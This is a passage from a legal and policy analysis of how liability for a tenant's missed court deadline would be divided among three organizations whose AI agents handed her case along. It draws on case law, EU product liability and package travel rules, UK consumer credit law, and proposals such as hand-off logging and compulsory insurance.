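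## When several organizations share liability

If the tenant sues all three organizations and the court finds each at fault, it must still decide how much she can collect from each. If B had also miscalculated her benefits and cost her $400, B alone would owe that $400. Nobody can divide the $9,000 that way, because she lost all of it at once when the deadline passed. Lawyers call such a loss indivisible, and legal systems differ on how to share it out.

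### When one of them cannot pay

In the earlier Shapley calculation, A's share was $6,000 and B's and C's were $1,500 each. A court would also weigh how careless each had been, but these figures are enough to compare the two liability rules. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, whereas joint and several liability lets the tenant collect the whole loss from any one of them, though never more than $9,000 in total.

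| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | $6,000 from A, $1,500 from B, $1,500 from C | $9,000 from any of them |
| A cannot pay | $3,000 | $9,000 from B or C |
| Neither A nor B can pay | $1,500 | $9,000 from C |

A defendant that has paid more than its share can bring a contribution claim against the others. If C pays the tenant $9,000, it can ask A for $6,000 and B for $1,500. If A is bankrupt, C recovers only B's $1,500 and ends up paying $7,500, five times its share. Some legal systems instead spread the missing share among the defendants that can still pay. B and C would then each pay $4,500, which includes half of A's $6,000.

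The tenant can collect from a defendant other than the one most at fault, so her lawyer will seek payment from whichever can pay. That could well be C, the charity. A might be a startup that has since closed and B a small firm without insurance, while C may have insurance against mistakes in its legal work. After paying, C would have to pursue the others at its own expense.

The choice of rule also changes how much C's calendar matters as evidence. If C can show that it had an urgent slot and would have offered it, C owes nothing. If it can't, it may have to pay $9,000 under joint and several liability, or $1,500 under several liability.

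*Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987) is the standard example of how harsh joint and several liability can be. Aloysia Wood was hurt at a Disney attraction when her fiancé's car rammed hers. The jury put 85% of the fault on the fiancé, 14% on Wood and 1% on Disney. Florida's supreme court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of the damages, which was everything except Wood's own share. Florida's legislature later abolished the rule for most cases.

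Defenders of the rule usually argue that someone has to bear the missing share, and that a careless defendant has a weaker claim to avoid it than the person it harmed. This argument is persuasive when the defendant is a company that ignored obvious warnings, but less so when it is a charity whose only fault was setting aside too few urgent appointments.

Legislatures have tried compromises. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole loss only if it bears more than half the responsibility. A, with two-thirds, would owe the full $9,000, while B and C would owe $1,500 each. This rule doesn't help the tenant if A can't pay. California keeps joint and several liability for financial losses but not for pain and suffering, so she could collect her whole loss there. English law also generally makes each party that causes the same damage liable for all of it.

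### Omissions that excuse each other

Neither rule helps the tenant against a defendant that isn't liable. If C had no urgent slot, B and C can each argue under the but-for test that the harm would have happened anyway because of the other's omission.

The same problem arose in *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), which involved a rental car with bad brakes and a driver who may not have tried to use them. Alabama's supreme court reasoned that the brakes could not have caused the accident if the driver never applied them. The rental company could therefore benefit undeservedly from the driver's carelessness.

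In that case there was at least a driver left to sue. If a court accepted both excuses in the tenant's case, only A would remain, and joint and several liability would be worth nothing to her once A went bankrupt. Some courts relax the but-for test where several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. But neither B's nor C's omission would have been enough alone, because neither would have hurt her if A had stated the deadline.

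### When she cannot prove whose mistake it was

Suppose instead that A never sent the tenant a copy of its brief and has deleted its log. She knows that C received no deadline, but not whether A left it out or B's agent dropped it. Ordinarily she would lose against both A and B, because she has to prove her case against each defendant separately. US courts have made a few exceptions for claimants in this position.

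#### *Summers v. Tice*

Charles Summers went quail hunting with two other men, who both fired in his direction. A pellet struck him in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. In 1948, California's supreme court held that both hunters had been careless and that each would be liable unless he could prove the pellet wasn't his.

The tenant could use this rule if she showed that A and B had both been careless, for instance because neither had tested whether its agent kept court dates when summarizing a case. Each would then have to prove that it had passed the deadline on. The rule would also give both a reason to keep their logs, since an organization that deletes them after 30 days can't clear itself.

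*Summers* fits poorly if only one organization was careless. Both hunters carelessly fired toward Summers, but A may have written a perfect brief that B's agent then garbled. Under *Summers*, a court cannot shift the burden to A merely because A was part of the chain. The tenant needs some evidence that each organization was careless, and the organization itself often holds that evidence.

#### *Ybarra v. Spangard*

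Joseph Ybarra went into the hospital for an appendix operation in 1939 and woke up with an injured shoulder. Ybarra had been unconscious and could not say who had caused the injury. In 1944, the same court let the case proceed against the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of Ybarra during the operation, and required them to explain what had happened. It reasoned that without this requirement, a patient would be helpless if the staff kept silent.

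The tenant is in a similar position once A hands her case on. She can't see what the agents tell each other, and each organization has custody of the case for a time. Of the three exceptions, this one also comes closest to accountability in Bovens's sense, because it makes the defendants explain themselves.

But Ybarra's healthy shoulder was injured during an appendix operation, which rarely happens unless someone has been careless. People miss court deadlines for many innocent reasons, including a shortage of advisers. Ybarra's doctors and nurses had also worked together on one patient, while A and C may never have heard of each other. Courts have mostly confined the rule to unconscious patients and would need some persuading to extend it to organizations connected only by software.

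#### Market-share liability

Judith Sindell developed a tumor that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and Sindell couldn't tell which had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court allowed such claimants to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its sales unless it proved that it had not made the pills.

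This rule is little use to the tenant, who knows exactly which three organizations handled her case. It might suit a different situation, in which thousands of people lose money because assistants drop deadlines and nobody keeps records of which assistant wrote which brief. Even then, the companies' products would have to carry roughly the same risk, as the DES pills did. AI agents do not. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, one model deactivated 70.4% of the conditions it was supposed to pass on and another 22.7%. If each had half the market, the rule would charge their makers equally. Dividing the bill by risk would give

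70.4 ÷ (70.4 + 22.7) ≈ 76%

to the first and 24% to the second. Sales figures would therefore subsidize the worse product, although regular tests of each agent could correct for this.

### When software picks the combination

All three exceptions assume that people or companies came together in some ordinary way, such as a hunting trip or an operation. In a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog, Srinivasan argues that liability law is poorly prepared for agents that assemble the group themselves. Current rules are based on a developer who builds a system, a deployer who integrates it and a user who directs it. When a coordinating agent picks specialists from other companies while working, no human has chosen that combination. Srinivasan thinks this strains three doctrines.

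Under the component-parts doctrine in product liability, a company that assembles a product is liable for the whole product, while the maker of a sound component generally is not, unless it took a substantial part in the assembly. This works for a car because the manufacturer picks the brakes in advance. A's developers never specified B, so a court would have to decide whether they "assembled" something they had never seen. The doctrine is even harder to apply to the tenant's chain, because B's agent picked C. B could argue that it was a component of A's service, and A could argue that B assembled the part that failed.

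The doctrine of respondeat superior makes employers liable for what employees do in the course of their work. Srinivasan argues that the doctrine depends on a principal who authorized the agent's actions, and that this authorization breaks down when agents delegate across company boundaries. The rules on joint wrongdoers could apply in theory, but a claimant must first show what each party contributed. Few systems record what passes between agents at each hand-off, so Srinivasan considers traceability the central problem.

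The natural reply is that people did choose, because A's managers let their agent search an open catalog when they could have given it a list of ten vetted charities. A company that lets a junior buyer order from any supplier can't later claim that nobody chose the supplier. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a white paper by the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay that supports this reply. Gervais and Nay argue that courts have never needed to look inside a mind to assign responsibility, since they infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. They conclude that courts can likewise attribute an AI system's behavior to the people and institutions behind it without treating the system as a legal person.

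The reply answers much of the argument about authorization. Although nobody authorized the tenant's chain as a whole, each company authorized its own link: A let its agent refer people, B let its agent accept and book, and C opened its calendar to automated requests. Employer liability would have been a problem even if a human clerk at A had picked B from a phone book, because B is a separate company.

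But the reply shows only that all three organizations are answerable for something. It doesn't set their shares or supply the missing records. California's AB 316 has the same limit. Lee and colleagues note that it preserves arguments about comparative fault, so A, B and C can still blame one another. The reply doesn't refute Srinivasan's case for mandatory logging or the request that lawmakers say how several developers should divide a loss. It also leaves the component-parts puzzle unresolved, though that puzzle would rarely decide a case like the tenant's, because US product liability generally excludes purely financial losses.

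As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided a case in which agents run by different organizations together harmed someone. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) came closest on whether the supplier of a component is liable. The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot sued the company that ran it, its founders and Google. A federal court in Florida dismissed some claims and let others proceed, including the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court tested that theory at trial. The case also concerned a single chatbot, whose suppliers had known each other for years. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) still saw essential gaps in liability in December 2026, especially for the developers of models.

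### The EU's new product liability rules

European lawmakers have answered some of these questions for products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers products first supplied after December 8, 2026 (a May 2026 correction changed the date from December 9). An agent already on sale stays under the old rules unless an update or its own continued learning changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

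The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. This applies even to free software if it is supplied as part of a business. But information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A might argue that its brief is also only information. A claimant would answer that the defect is in the software that wrote the brief.

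#### Whether B's agent is a component of A's

A manufacturer is also liable, along with the component's own manufacturer, for a defective component that someone connects to its product within its control. Control includes consenting to the connection. In the recitals, which explain the rules, the European Union gives the example of a smart television advertised with a video app that the buyer has to download from another company. If the app is defective, the television's manufacturer is liable along with the app's manufacturer.

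The recitals add that a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component. A would therefore not become liable for B's agent just because its agent supports A2A or suggested B. A's position would be much weaker if it had presented B as "our benefits specialist".

Srinivasan worries about a case between those two, in which A's agent finds B and connects to it without anyone at A knowing. The directive does not specify whether an agent's choice counts as its manufacturer's consent. A could also argue that B's agent is a digital service that does not qualify as a component. A digital service qualifies only if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and A's agent could have called another benefits checker.

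The directive is clearer on unpredictable behavior. A court assessing whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. A's agent could therefore be defective if it sends incomplete briefs to agents that foreseeably rely on them, whatever B's status.

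#### Several defendants and hidden evidence

When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the directive requires joint and several liability. National law governs claims among the businesses. A business cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that someone else contributed to the damage, although the victim's own fault can reduce it. Nor can a business limit its liability to the victim by contract.

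The rules on evidence address much of the imbalance described earlier. A claimant who presents a plausible case can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within reason and with protection for trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile a new document from its data. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to comply, if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

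A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

The directive's disclosure rule covers evidence held by the defendant and leaves evidence held by anyone else to national law. In a chain of organizations, a claimant who sued only A could demand A's logs but might have no way to get C's calendar.

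#### Why the tenant's loss falls outside it

None of this helps the tenant, because the directive compensates only for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of private data. The recitals expressly exclude pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money that does not follow from one of those harms, and her $9,000 loss is of this kind. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that companies that sell agents under their own brand are liable even without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

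Much depends on this distinction, as a different chain shows. Suppose A's brief omits the line about a patient's penicillin allergy, B doesn't ask, and C's agent orders penicillin. The patient spends two weeks in the hospital and loses $9,000 in wages. One line is missing and the sum is $9,000, as in the tenant's case, but these wages result from a personal injury. If the agents are defective, the directive therefore covers them, and the patient can collect the full amount from any of the liable manufacturers.

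If the eviction caused a medically recognized psychological illness, she could recover only the losses that resulted from the illness. To recover the $9,000 itself, she would need to bring a claim under national law and meet its ordinary burden of proof.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive for claims of that sort, the AI Liability Directive, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. National law would have determined which losses counted, so the directive could have covered purely financial ones. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The tenant would still have had to prove that the defendant was at fault.

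In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on AI governance, said lawmakers were concerned that recent incidents with AI agents had exposed gaps in the law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability legislation in an October debate. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

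### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems but does not itself give victims a right to damages, so it would not fill the tenant's gap. It does assign roles, though. Digitalisierung & Recht's *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung* explains that a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-private purposes.

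| | Likely role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | Provider of its assistant | It offers the assistant under its own name, even if another company supplies the model |
| B | Provider of its benefits agent | It offers the agent under its own name |
| C | Deployer, if it bought its appointment agent | It uses another company's system in its work |
| The tenant | Neither | She uses A's assistant privately |

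Each organization has a role only for its own agent, so no one has a role that covers the whole chain. If organization A sends a task to organization B's agent, A does not obviously become a deployer of that agent, because B still runs it. Srinivasan similarly argues that responsibility is spread among the providers of models, systems and tools, none of whom can see the whole sequence of decisions.

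The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and a company's role can change depending on how it uses a system. Digitalisierung & Recht gives the example of a business that uses a general-purpose agent to evaluate job applicants. The business can become the provider of a high-risk system in place of the original provider. Something similar could happen if a public authority used B's agent to decide who receives benefits. B's informal check for a tenant is probably not high-risk.

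The European Union has also delayed those duties. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

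Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Digitalisierung & Recht reports that, on early readings, the Commission's guidelines also call for an autonomous agent to disclose whom it is acting for, and that a vague label such as "assistant" is not enough. The guidelines aren't binding, but if B's agent had followed them, the tenant would at least have known that she had left A.

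### What companies agree among themselves

When the law doesn't settle who bears a loss, contracts often do, and many companies start by assigning it to the user. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their own AI agents cause. According to Digitalisierung & Recht, xAI's Grok Bot began making phone calls for US users in November 2026, and its terms name the user as the "caller of record" and make the user solely responsible.

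Companies divide liability among themselves mainly through indemnities and liability caps. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse the other side for certain claims. Suppose A will refer tenants to C, the charity, only if C agrees to cover any claim that arises from an appointment. If a tenant then collects $9,000 from A, C must reimburse A, and so pays six times its share for a deadline that A left out. Many courts read such clauses narrowly when a company uses them to pass on the cost of its own carelessness, but C would need to hire a lawyer to make that argument.

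A liability cap has the opposite effect. Suppose A sends B 1,000 tenants a year and pays $1 for each benefits check, and their contract limits B's liability to one year's fees, or $1,000. If A pays the tenant in full and asks B for its $1,500 share, A gets only $1,000. If ten tenants lose money in the same year, B's shares total $15,000, but A still gets only $1,000. B would then have little financial reason to teach its agent to ask about court dates.

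Neither clause binds the tenant, who didn't sign the contract. She can still sue B for whatever the law allows, subject to any terms she herself accepted from B. Contracts may also cover only part of the chain. A has an agreement with B, but B's agent may have booked with C through a public calendar. Only the general law on contribution would then govern claims between A and C. If A's agent found B in an open catalog, there may be no contract at all.

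Companies could also use contracts to protect the weakest member of a chain. Under the EU's directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree in advance not to seek repayment from that company if the software proves defective. A referral network could ask its members to make a similar promise to charities. That would protect C from claims by A and B, but a tenant could still collect the full $9,000 from C directly. To guard against that, C would need an indemnity from A, which would be worthless if A went bankrupt without insurance to back it.

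## Rules that make one organization answer for the whole chain

Even under joint and several liability, the tenant has to show that an organization was at fault before she can collect from it. In a few other fields, lawmakers have spared people much of that work by naming one organization in advance to answer for the others. That organization is left to recover the money from them afterward.

### Package travel in the EU

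Someone who buys a package holiday depends on an airline, a hotel and perhaps a bus company that she has never dealt with. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2302* (2015), usually called the Package Travel Directive, makes the organizer responsible for all of them. If a service falls short, the organizer must normally fix the problem, and it owes compensation for any damage. It must also help travelers in difficulty, for instance by finding them other travel arrangements.

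The organizer owes no compensation if it proves that the traveler or extraordinary circumstances caused the problem, or that someone unconnected with the trip caused it in a way that was unforeseeable or unavoidable. It cannot escape liability by blaming the hotel. The courts applied an earlier version of this rule strictly in *X v. Kuoni Travel* (2021). A hotel electrician in Sri Lanka had raped a British guest while pretending to show her a shortcut to reception. The tour company, Kuoni, did not employ him, but the EU's Court of Justice held that an organizer is responsible for its suppliers' employees when they carry out the package contract, and the UK Supreme Court then found Kuoni liable.

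After paying, the organizer can seek repayment from whoever contributed to the problem. It must also hold security, such as insurance, to refund travelers and bring them home if it goes bankrupt. The directive excludes most day trips, business travel booked under a general agreement, and occasional nonprofit trips for a limited group. A contract can cap compensation at three times the price of the trip, except for personal injury and damage caused deliberately or through negligence.

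A similar law for advice services would let the tenant claim her $9,000 from A without finding out who lost the deadline. The duty to help might be worth more to her than the money, because if she noticed that June 24 was too late, she could call A, and A would have to look for another adviser. But the bankruptcy rule would need rewriting, because it protects what customers have paid and she paid nothing.

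#### When separate bookings become a package

Srinivasan worries about combinations of agents that no human chose in advance. A similar problem arose in travel law when customers began assembling their own trips online. The European Parliament and Council explained in the recitals to the 2015 directive that it should make no difference whether a company combines the services beforehand or at the traveler's request.

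Even bookings with separate companies can form a package. Under the 2015 rules, this happened if the first company passed the traveler's name, payment details and email address to a second, and she booked with the second within 24 hours. The first company then became the organizer. A looser connection created only a "linked travel arrangement". The company that arranged it had to protect the money it received against its own bankruptcy, but did not answer for the other company's service.

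A revision, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/1024* (2026), abolishes this weaker category. Lawmakers found that it confused people and saw no evidence that it brought travelers tangible benefits. The revision also widens the definition of a package, so that any personal data identifying the traveler to both companies will be enough, such as a phone number but not an IP address. A company that invites her to add another service without creating a package must warn her that the directive won't protect her. If it invites her before her first booking without this warning, and she books both services there within 24 hours, it becomes the organizer. The revision took effect on May 28, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Package travel* (2026), but will bind companies only from about March 2029.

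In *The EU Package Travel Directive is no longer really about package holidays*, the law firm CMS sees a shift toward regulating whoever controls the customer's journey. It is unclear whether that includes AI assistants. If a traveler's own assistant books her flight and then gives her details to a hotel, the data rule doesn't apply, because the airline hasn't passed her details on. The two bookings might still form a package if the assistant counts as a single "point of sale", but the directive was not written with assistants in mind.

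Copying the data rule for other services would also give A a reason not to brief B. If sending a brief made A responsible for the whole chain, A could avoid that responsibility by giving the tenant a phone number and letting her explain everything again. It would be better to make A responsible whenever it chooses B, whether or not it passes on any facts.

#### How the travel rules work in practice

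In a 2023 impact assessment, the European Commission reported that 11% of package travelers had experienced problems and 4.4% had lost money. It estimated their losses at €540 million to €1.6 billion in a normal year. That estimate looks too high even on the Commission's own assumptions. The Commission started from €5.4 billion, but travelers spent €94 billion a year on packages, and 4.4% of that is about €4.1 billion. Starting from €4.1 billion, the same method gives losses of roughly €410 million to €1.2 billion. Consumer organizations also told the Commission that, even before the pandemic, travelers often got refunds only after complaining.

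Many customers don't know they have these rights. The European Parliament's *The performance of the Package Travel Directive and broader consumer protection issues* (2023) examined 30 travel websites. Only six mentioned protection against bankruptcy, and none explained how to settle a dispute out of court. Consumer organizations described a "ping pong" in which companies sent customers back and forth over refunds, which naming one organizer should prevent. They also complained that companies avoided the rules on linked bookings by waiting until just after the 24-hour limit. The revised definition of a package keeps that limit, and an agent could easily schedule its message for a minute after it passes.

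The British government's business department (BEIS) estimated in *Package Travel Directive* (2018) that adopting the 2015 directive would cost businesses a net £103 million a year. None of this evidence compares protected travelers with similar unprotected ones, so it can't show how much the rules reduce losses.

### Payments by card and bank transfer

Section 75 of the UK's *Consumer Credit Act 1974* gives a credit card customer a claim against the card issuer if a seller misleads her or breaks its contract with her. The section applies to items priced above £100 and up to £30,000. The issuer and the seller are jointly and severally liable, and the issuer can recover its payment and legal costs from the seller.

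Suppose a tenant in England pays a housing lawyer £180 by credit card, and the lawyer carelessly misses her deadline. Under section 75, she can claim her whole loss from the card issuer, not just the £180, even if the issuer has never dealt with the lawyer. Card companies objected to this, but in 2006 the Court of Appeal held that section 75 applies even when another bank signed up the seller.

A government committee on consumer credit proposed the rule in 1971, according to Practical Law's *Connected lender liability under section 75 of the CCA* (2016). The committee saw the lender and seller as partners in a venture that profited both. That reasoning fits A well if B pays it for referrals, but less well if A refers her to a charity without being paid.

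Section 75 does not cover debit cards, or charge cards that customers must pay off in full each period. It also may not apply when a middleman takes the money, because the law requires a link between the customer, the lender and the seller. If A collected the tenant's £180 and paid the lawyer itself, she might lose her claim against the card issuer. She would have no claim against the issuer over C's appointment, because it was free.

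A weaker rule, section 75A, covers some loans for more expensive purchases. The customer can turn to the lender only if the seller is bankrupt, can't be found or doesn't respond, or if she has taken reasonable steps against the seller without success. A law for agents could similarly make A liable only as a backup, but the tenant would then first have to work out whom to pursue. The Treasury left both sections unchanged in May 2026 pending further work, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT publishes policy statement on reform of the Consumer Credit Act 1974* (2026).

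In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects people against payments they did not authorize. A customer whose debit card is stolen and used generally loses no more than $50 if she tells her bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and no more than $500 if she reports it later. She can lose more if she doesn't report unauthorized payments within 60 days after they appear on a statement. If she disputes a payment, the bank has to prove that she authorized it, and the bank must pursue the thief or other companies itself. But in 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren's office reported that banks had repaid less than half the money customers claimed for unauthorized payments through Zelle.

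The act does not cover a payment made by someone the customer gave her card or login to, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. It is unclear how this applies to software. If she gave A access to her account and A paid the wrong lawyer, her bank would probably argue that she had authorized A. The $9,000 loss was not a payment, so the act would not cover it in any case.

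### English councils and their contractors

The Local Government Act 1974 lets the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman treat a contractor's conduct as the conduct of the English council that hired it. Suppose the tenant had used a council's homelessness service, and the council had hired A, B and C to run it. She would complain to the council first and then, if necessary, to the ombudsman, without having to know which contractor lost the deadline.

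The ombudsman is also a forum in Bovens's sense. It can demand records from the council and its contractors, publish its findings, and recommend an apology, a payment and a change in procedure. Its recommendations are not binding, but councils nearly always follow them. Whether the council can recover the cost from B depends on its contracts. In 2023–24 the ombudsman found fault in about 80% of the complaints it investigated in detail. That figure covers all kinds of complaints, not just those about contractors, and the ombudsman had already screened out most other complaints.

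The rule applies only when the council has a function of its own to perform. If council staff merely mentioned C to the tenant, C would not be acting on the council's behalf. A private assistant such as A has no public function, so a legislature would have to give it one or give an ombudsman power over private referrals.

### Proposals for AI agents

Srinivasan offers lawmakers three ways to divide liability among developers, without choosing among them: joint and several liability, proportional fault, and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible.

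The European Parliament went further in two resolutions, neither of which became law. In 2017 it suggested compulsory insurance for some robots and a fund for victims not covered by insurance. In 2020 it proposed making all operators of an AI system jointly and severally liable and requiring operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance.

Another approach is to hold a marketplace responsible for its members. The European Law Institute, a network of lawyers and academics, drafted such a rule for online platforms in 2019. A platform would be liable alongside a supplier if customers could reasonably believe that the platform had a dominant influence over the supplier. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes agent markets with audits, reputation systems and controlled access to outside data, mainly to guard against dangerous abilities that might emerge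 from groups of agents. The operator of such a market could also exclude a benefits agent that never asked about deadlines, which strengthens the case for making the operator pay.

| Proposal | Who has proposed it | What it would give the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption against the first organization | Srinivasan, as an option | A claim against A, unless A rebuts the presumption |
| Joint liability | Srinivasan, as an option; the European Parliament | The whole $9,000 from any liable organization |
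| Proportional fault | Srinivasan, as an option | A separate share from each |
| Compulsory insurance or a fund | The European Parliament | Money even if a liable organization is bankrupt |
| Liability for the marketplace | The European Law Institute, for platforms | A claim against the marketplace as well as its member |
| Logging at every hand-off | Srinivasan | Evidence, but no new defendant |

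Srinivasan wants each log record to identify the agent that acted, its developer, the instructions it received and what it produced. These records would help with any of the other proposals, since A can't recover money from B without evidence of what B did.

#### The presumption applied to the tenant

Under a presumption against A, the tenant would have to show that A started the chain and that she lost $9,000. A would pay her and then seek B's and C's shares from them, which are $1,500 each using the earlier figures.

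Suppose A had stated the deadline and B had ignored it. Srinivasan does not say what would rebut the presumption, but a signed copy of the complete brief would be A's best evidence. If a court accepted it, the victim would have to start again with B. A presumption therefore saves the victim from having to find out who was at fault only when the first organization can't show that the fault was somewhere else. The organizer of a package holiday, by contrast, can't avoid liability by showing that another company was at fault.

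The rule also has to identify the first organization. If she ran an open-source assistant on her own laptop, she would be its operator. Srinivasan's version holds the developer responsible, so she would not have to answer for her own loss. But the developer might be a volunteer who gave the software away.

#### Insurance applied to the tenant

No presumption helps her if A is bankrupt, but compulsory insurance would. In the earlier example, careful checking still left 0.2% of tenants with a loss, or $18 per referral on average. If an insurer added 25% for its own costs, the premium would be

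$18 × 1.25 = $22.50

A earns only $1 per referral, so it could not pay this premium for every tenant. But if only one in 100 of its referrals involves an eviction and the rest carry almost no risk, the premium spread over all of them would be about 23 cents per referral. Other users would then subsidize tenants.

Without data, an insurer might be unable to tell a careful company from one whose referrals went wrong 1% of the time. It might then assume the worst and charge far more, $112.50. However, data would accumulate quickly once someone collected them. Over 10,000 eviction referrals, a careful company would have about 20 losses and a careless one about 100, a difference too large to be chance. But A's records show completed tasks, not missed deadlines, so insurers would need reports of what happened to people afterward. Even good data would not remove the risk that a faulty update affects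 thousands of people at once.

A compensation fund could cover people whom no insurer will protect. But if it charged every company the same, careful companies would help pay for the losses careless ones cause. With equal numbers of each, the average loss would be $54 per eviction referral, three times the average for a careful company. The fund could reduce this problem by charging more to companies with worse records.

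Travel offers some evidence on both arrangements. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2023), organizers in some countries struggled to get bankruptcy cover, especially in a crisis. The Commission expected a strict set of measures, including a compulsory crisis fund, to protect travelers best but to cost so much that leaving the law unchanged would be more efficient. The revised directive instead lets governments require backup funds, normally paid for by organizers. Transition Pathways' *Revised Package Travel Directive now in force* describes the revision as a response to the pandemic and the collapse of the tour operator Thomas Cook.

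### Should the first organization pay for what it can't control?

A can rewrite its own brief, but it can't make B ask questions or give C more advisers. Making A pay for their mistakes therefore seems unfair, and it may weaken B's reasons to be careful. Section 75 puts card issuers in much the same position, and the usual defense is that they can recover the money from the seller. A could do the same, but only if it can identify B and prove B's part in the mistake, and only if B is solvent. A tour operator usually has a contract with the hotel before it sells the trip, whereas A may have found B only a second before the handoff.

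A controls whom it chooses. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) point out in *Redrawing the AI Map* that open protocols standardize how agents connect but leave the coordinating agent's owner in charge of ranking, selection and substitution. That control supports making A responsible for a bad choice. It is a weaker reason to make A pay when a well-chosen B makes a rare mistake. In that case, the argument for making A pay has to be that it spares the victim the search for who was responsible and spreads the cost.

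Hydari and Muzaffar also argue that some responsibility can't move between companies. A company can easily outsource a task if the result is easy to check and a contract can transfer responsibility for it. Where the result is hard to check, or the law ties responsibility to a particular professional, someone must keep control of the evidence, the review and the final approval. For example, a lawyer remains responsible for a court filing even if software found every citation. By this reasoning, A could outsource copying a court date, which anyone can check against the papers, but could not take over C's lawyers' duty to give competent advice.

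Their paper develops and illustrates a theory but doesn't test it on data. It also points to a limit on every rule that names one payer. The law can make A pay the $9,000, but C's lawyers must still answer for their advice. Hydari and Muzaffar expect insurance, certification and warranties to make more kinds of responsibility transferable over time.

### Would only the largest platforms survive?

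A company that pays for mistakes made anywhere in the chain has good reason to deal only with partners it owns or can control. Large platforms could do this most easily, and could also pay a series of claims that would bankrupt a startup.

Package travel suggests this outcome isn't inevitable. Organizers have answered for their suppliers since the 1990s, yet the European Commission says the sector consists largely of small and very small businesses. Organizers can share the risk through insurance and guarantee funds, and most include the cost in the price of their trips. An organization that makes referrals for free can't recover the cost that way. A legislature could exempt charities from repaying A, or limit the rule to companies that earn money from referrals. If it also exempted small companies from liability to the user, she would lose her protection whenever her assistant came from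 a startup.

### People who never used the agent

These rules also differ in whom they protect. The travel directive covers everyone entitled to go on the trip, including a child who booked nothing, while Section 75 protects the cardholder. This difference would matter if the tenant's brother shared her apartment and lost his home in the same eviction, because he never spoke to A and may not know that an agent was involved.

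Companies and researchers rarely describe what people affected by an AI agent's action can do about it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers. Effects on third parties were clear in 30, but only two documents clearly described how to undo or repair an agent's action. One described how to challenge an action, and it was a general guide to designing AI that people can contest, not an account of a working agent. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and one person did most of the coding. Companies may also have complaint procedures they don't publish, so the counts don't measure how many offer a remedy.

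Shi and DiFranzo argue that detailed records can take the place of accountability if they help developers find bugs but give nobody the power to demand a repair, which is a reason for caution about compulsory logging. They recommend that each consequential action have an identifier that an affected person can use to reach whoever is responsible, without seeing the whole record. For the brother, that could mean a notice with a case number, the name of the organization that answers for the chain, and a deadline for objecting. The notice would have to leave out his sister's income and her conversation with A.
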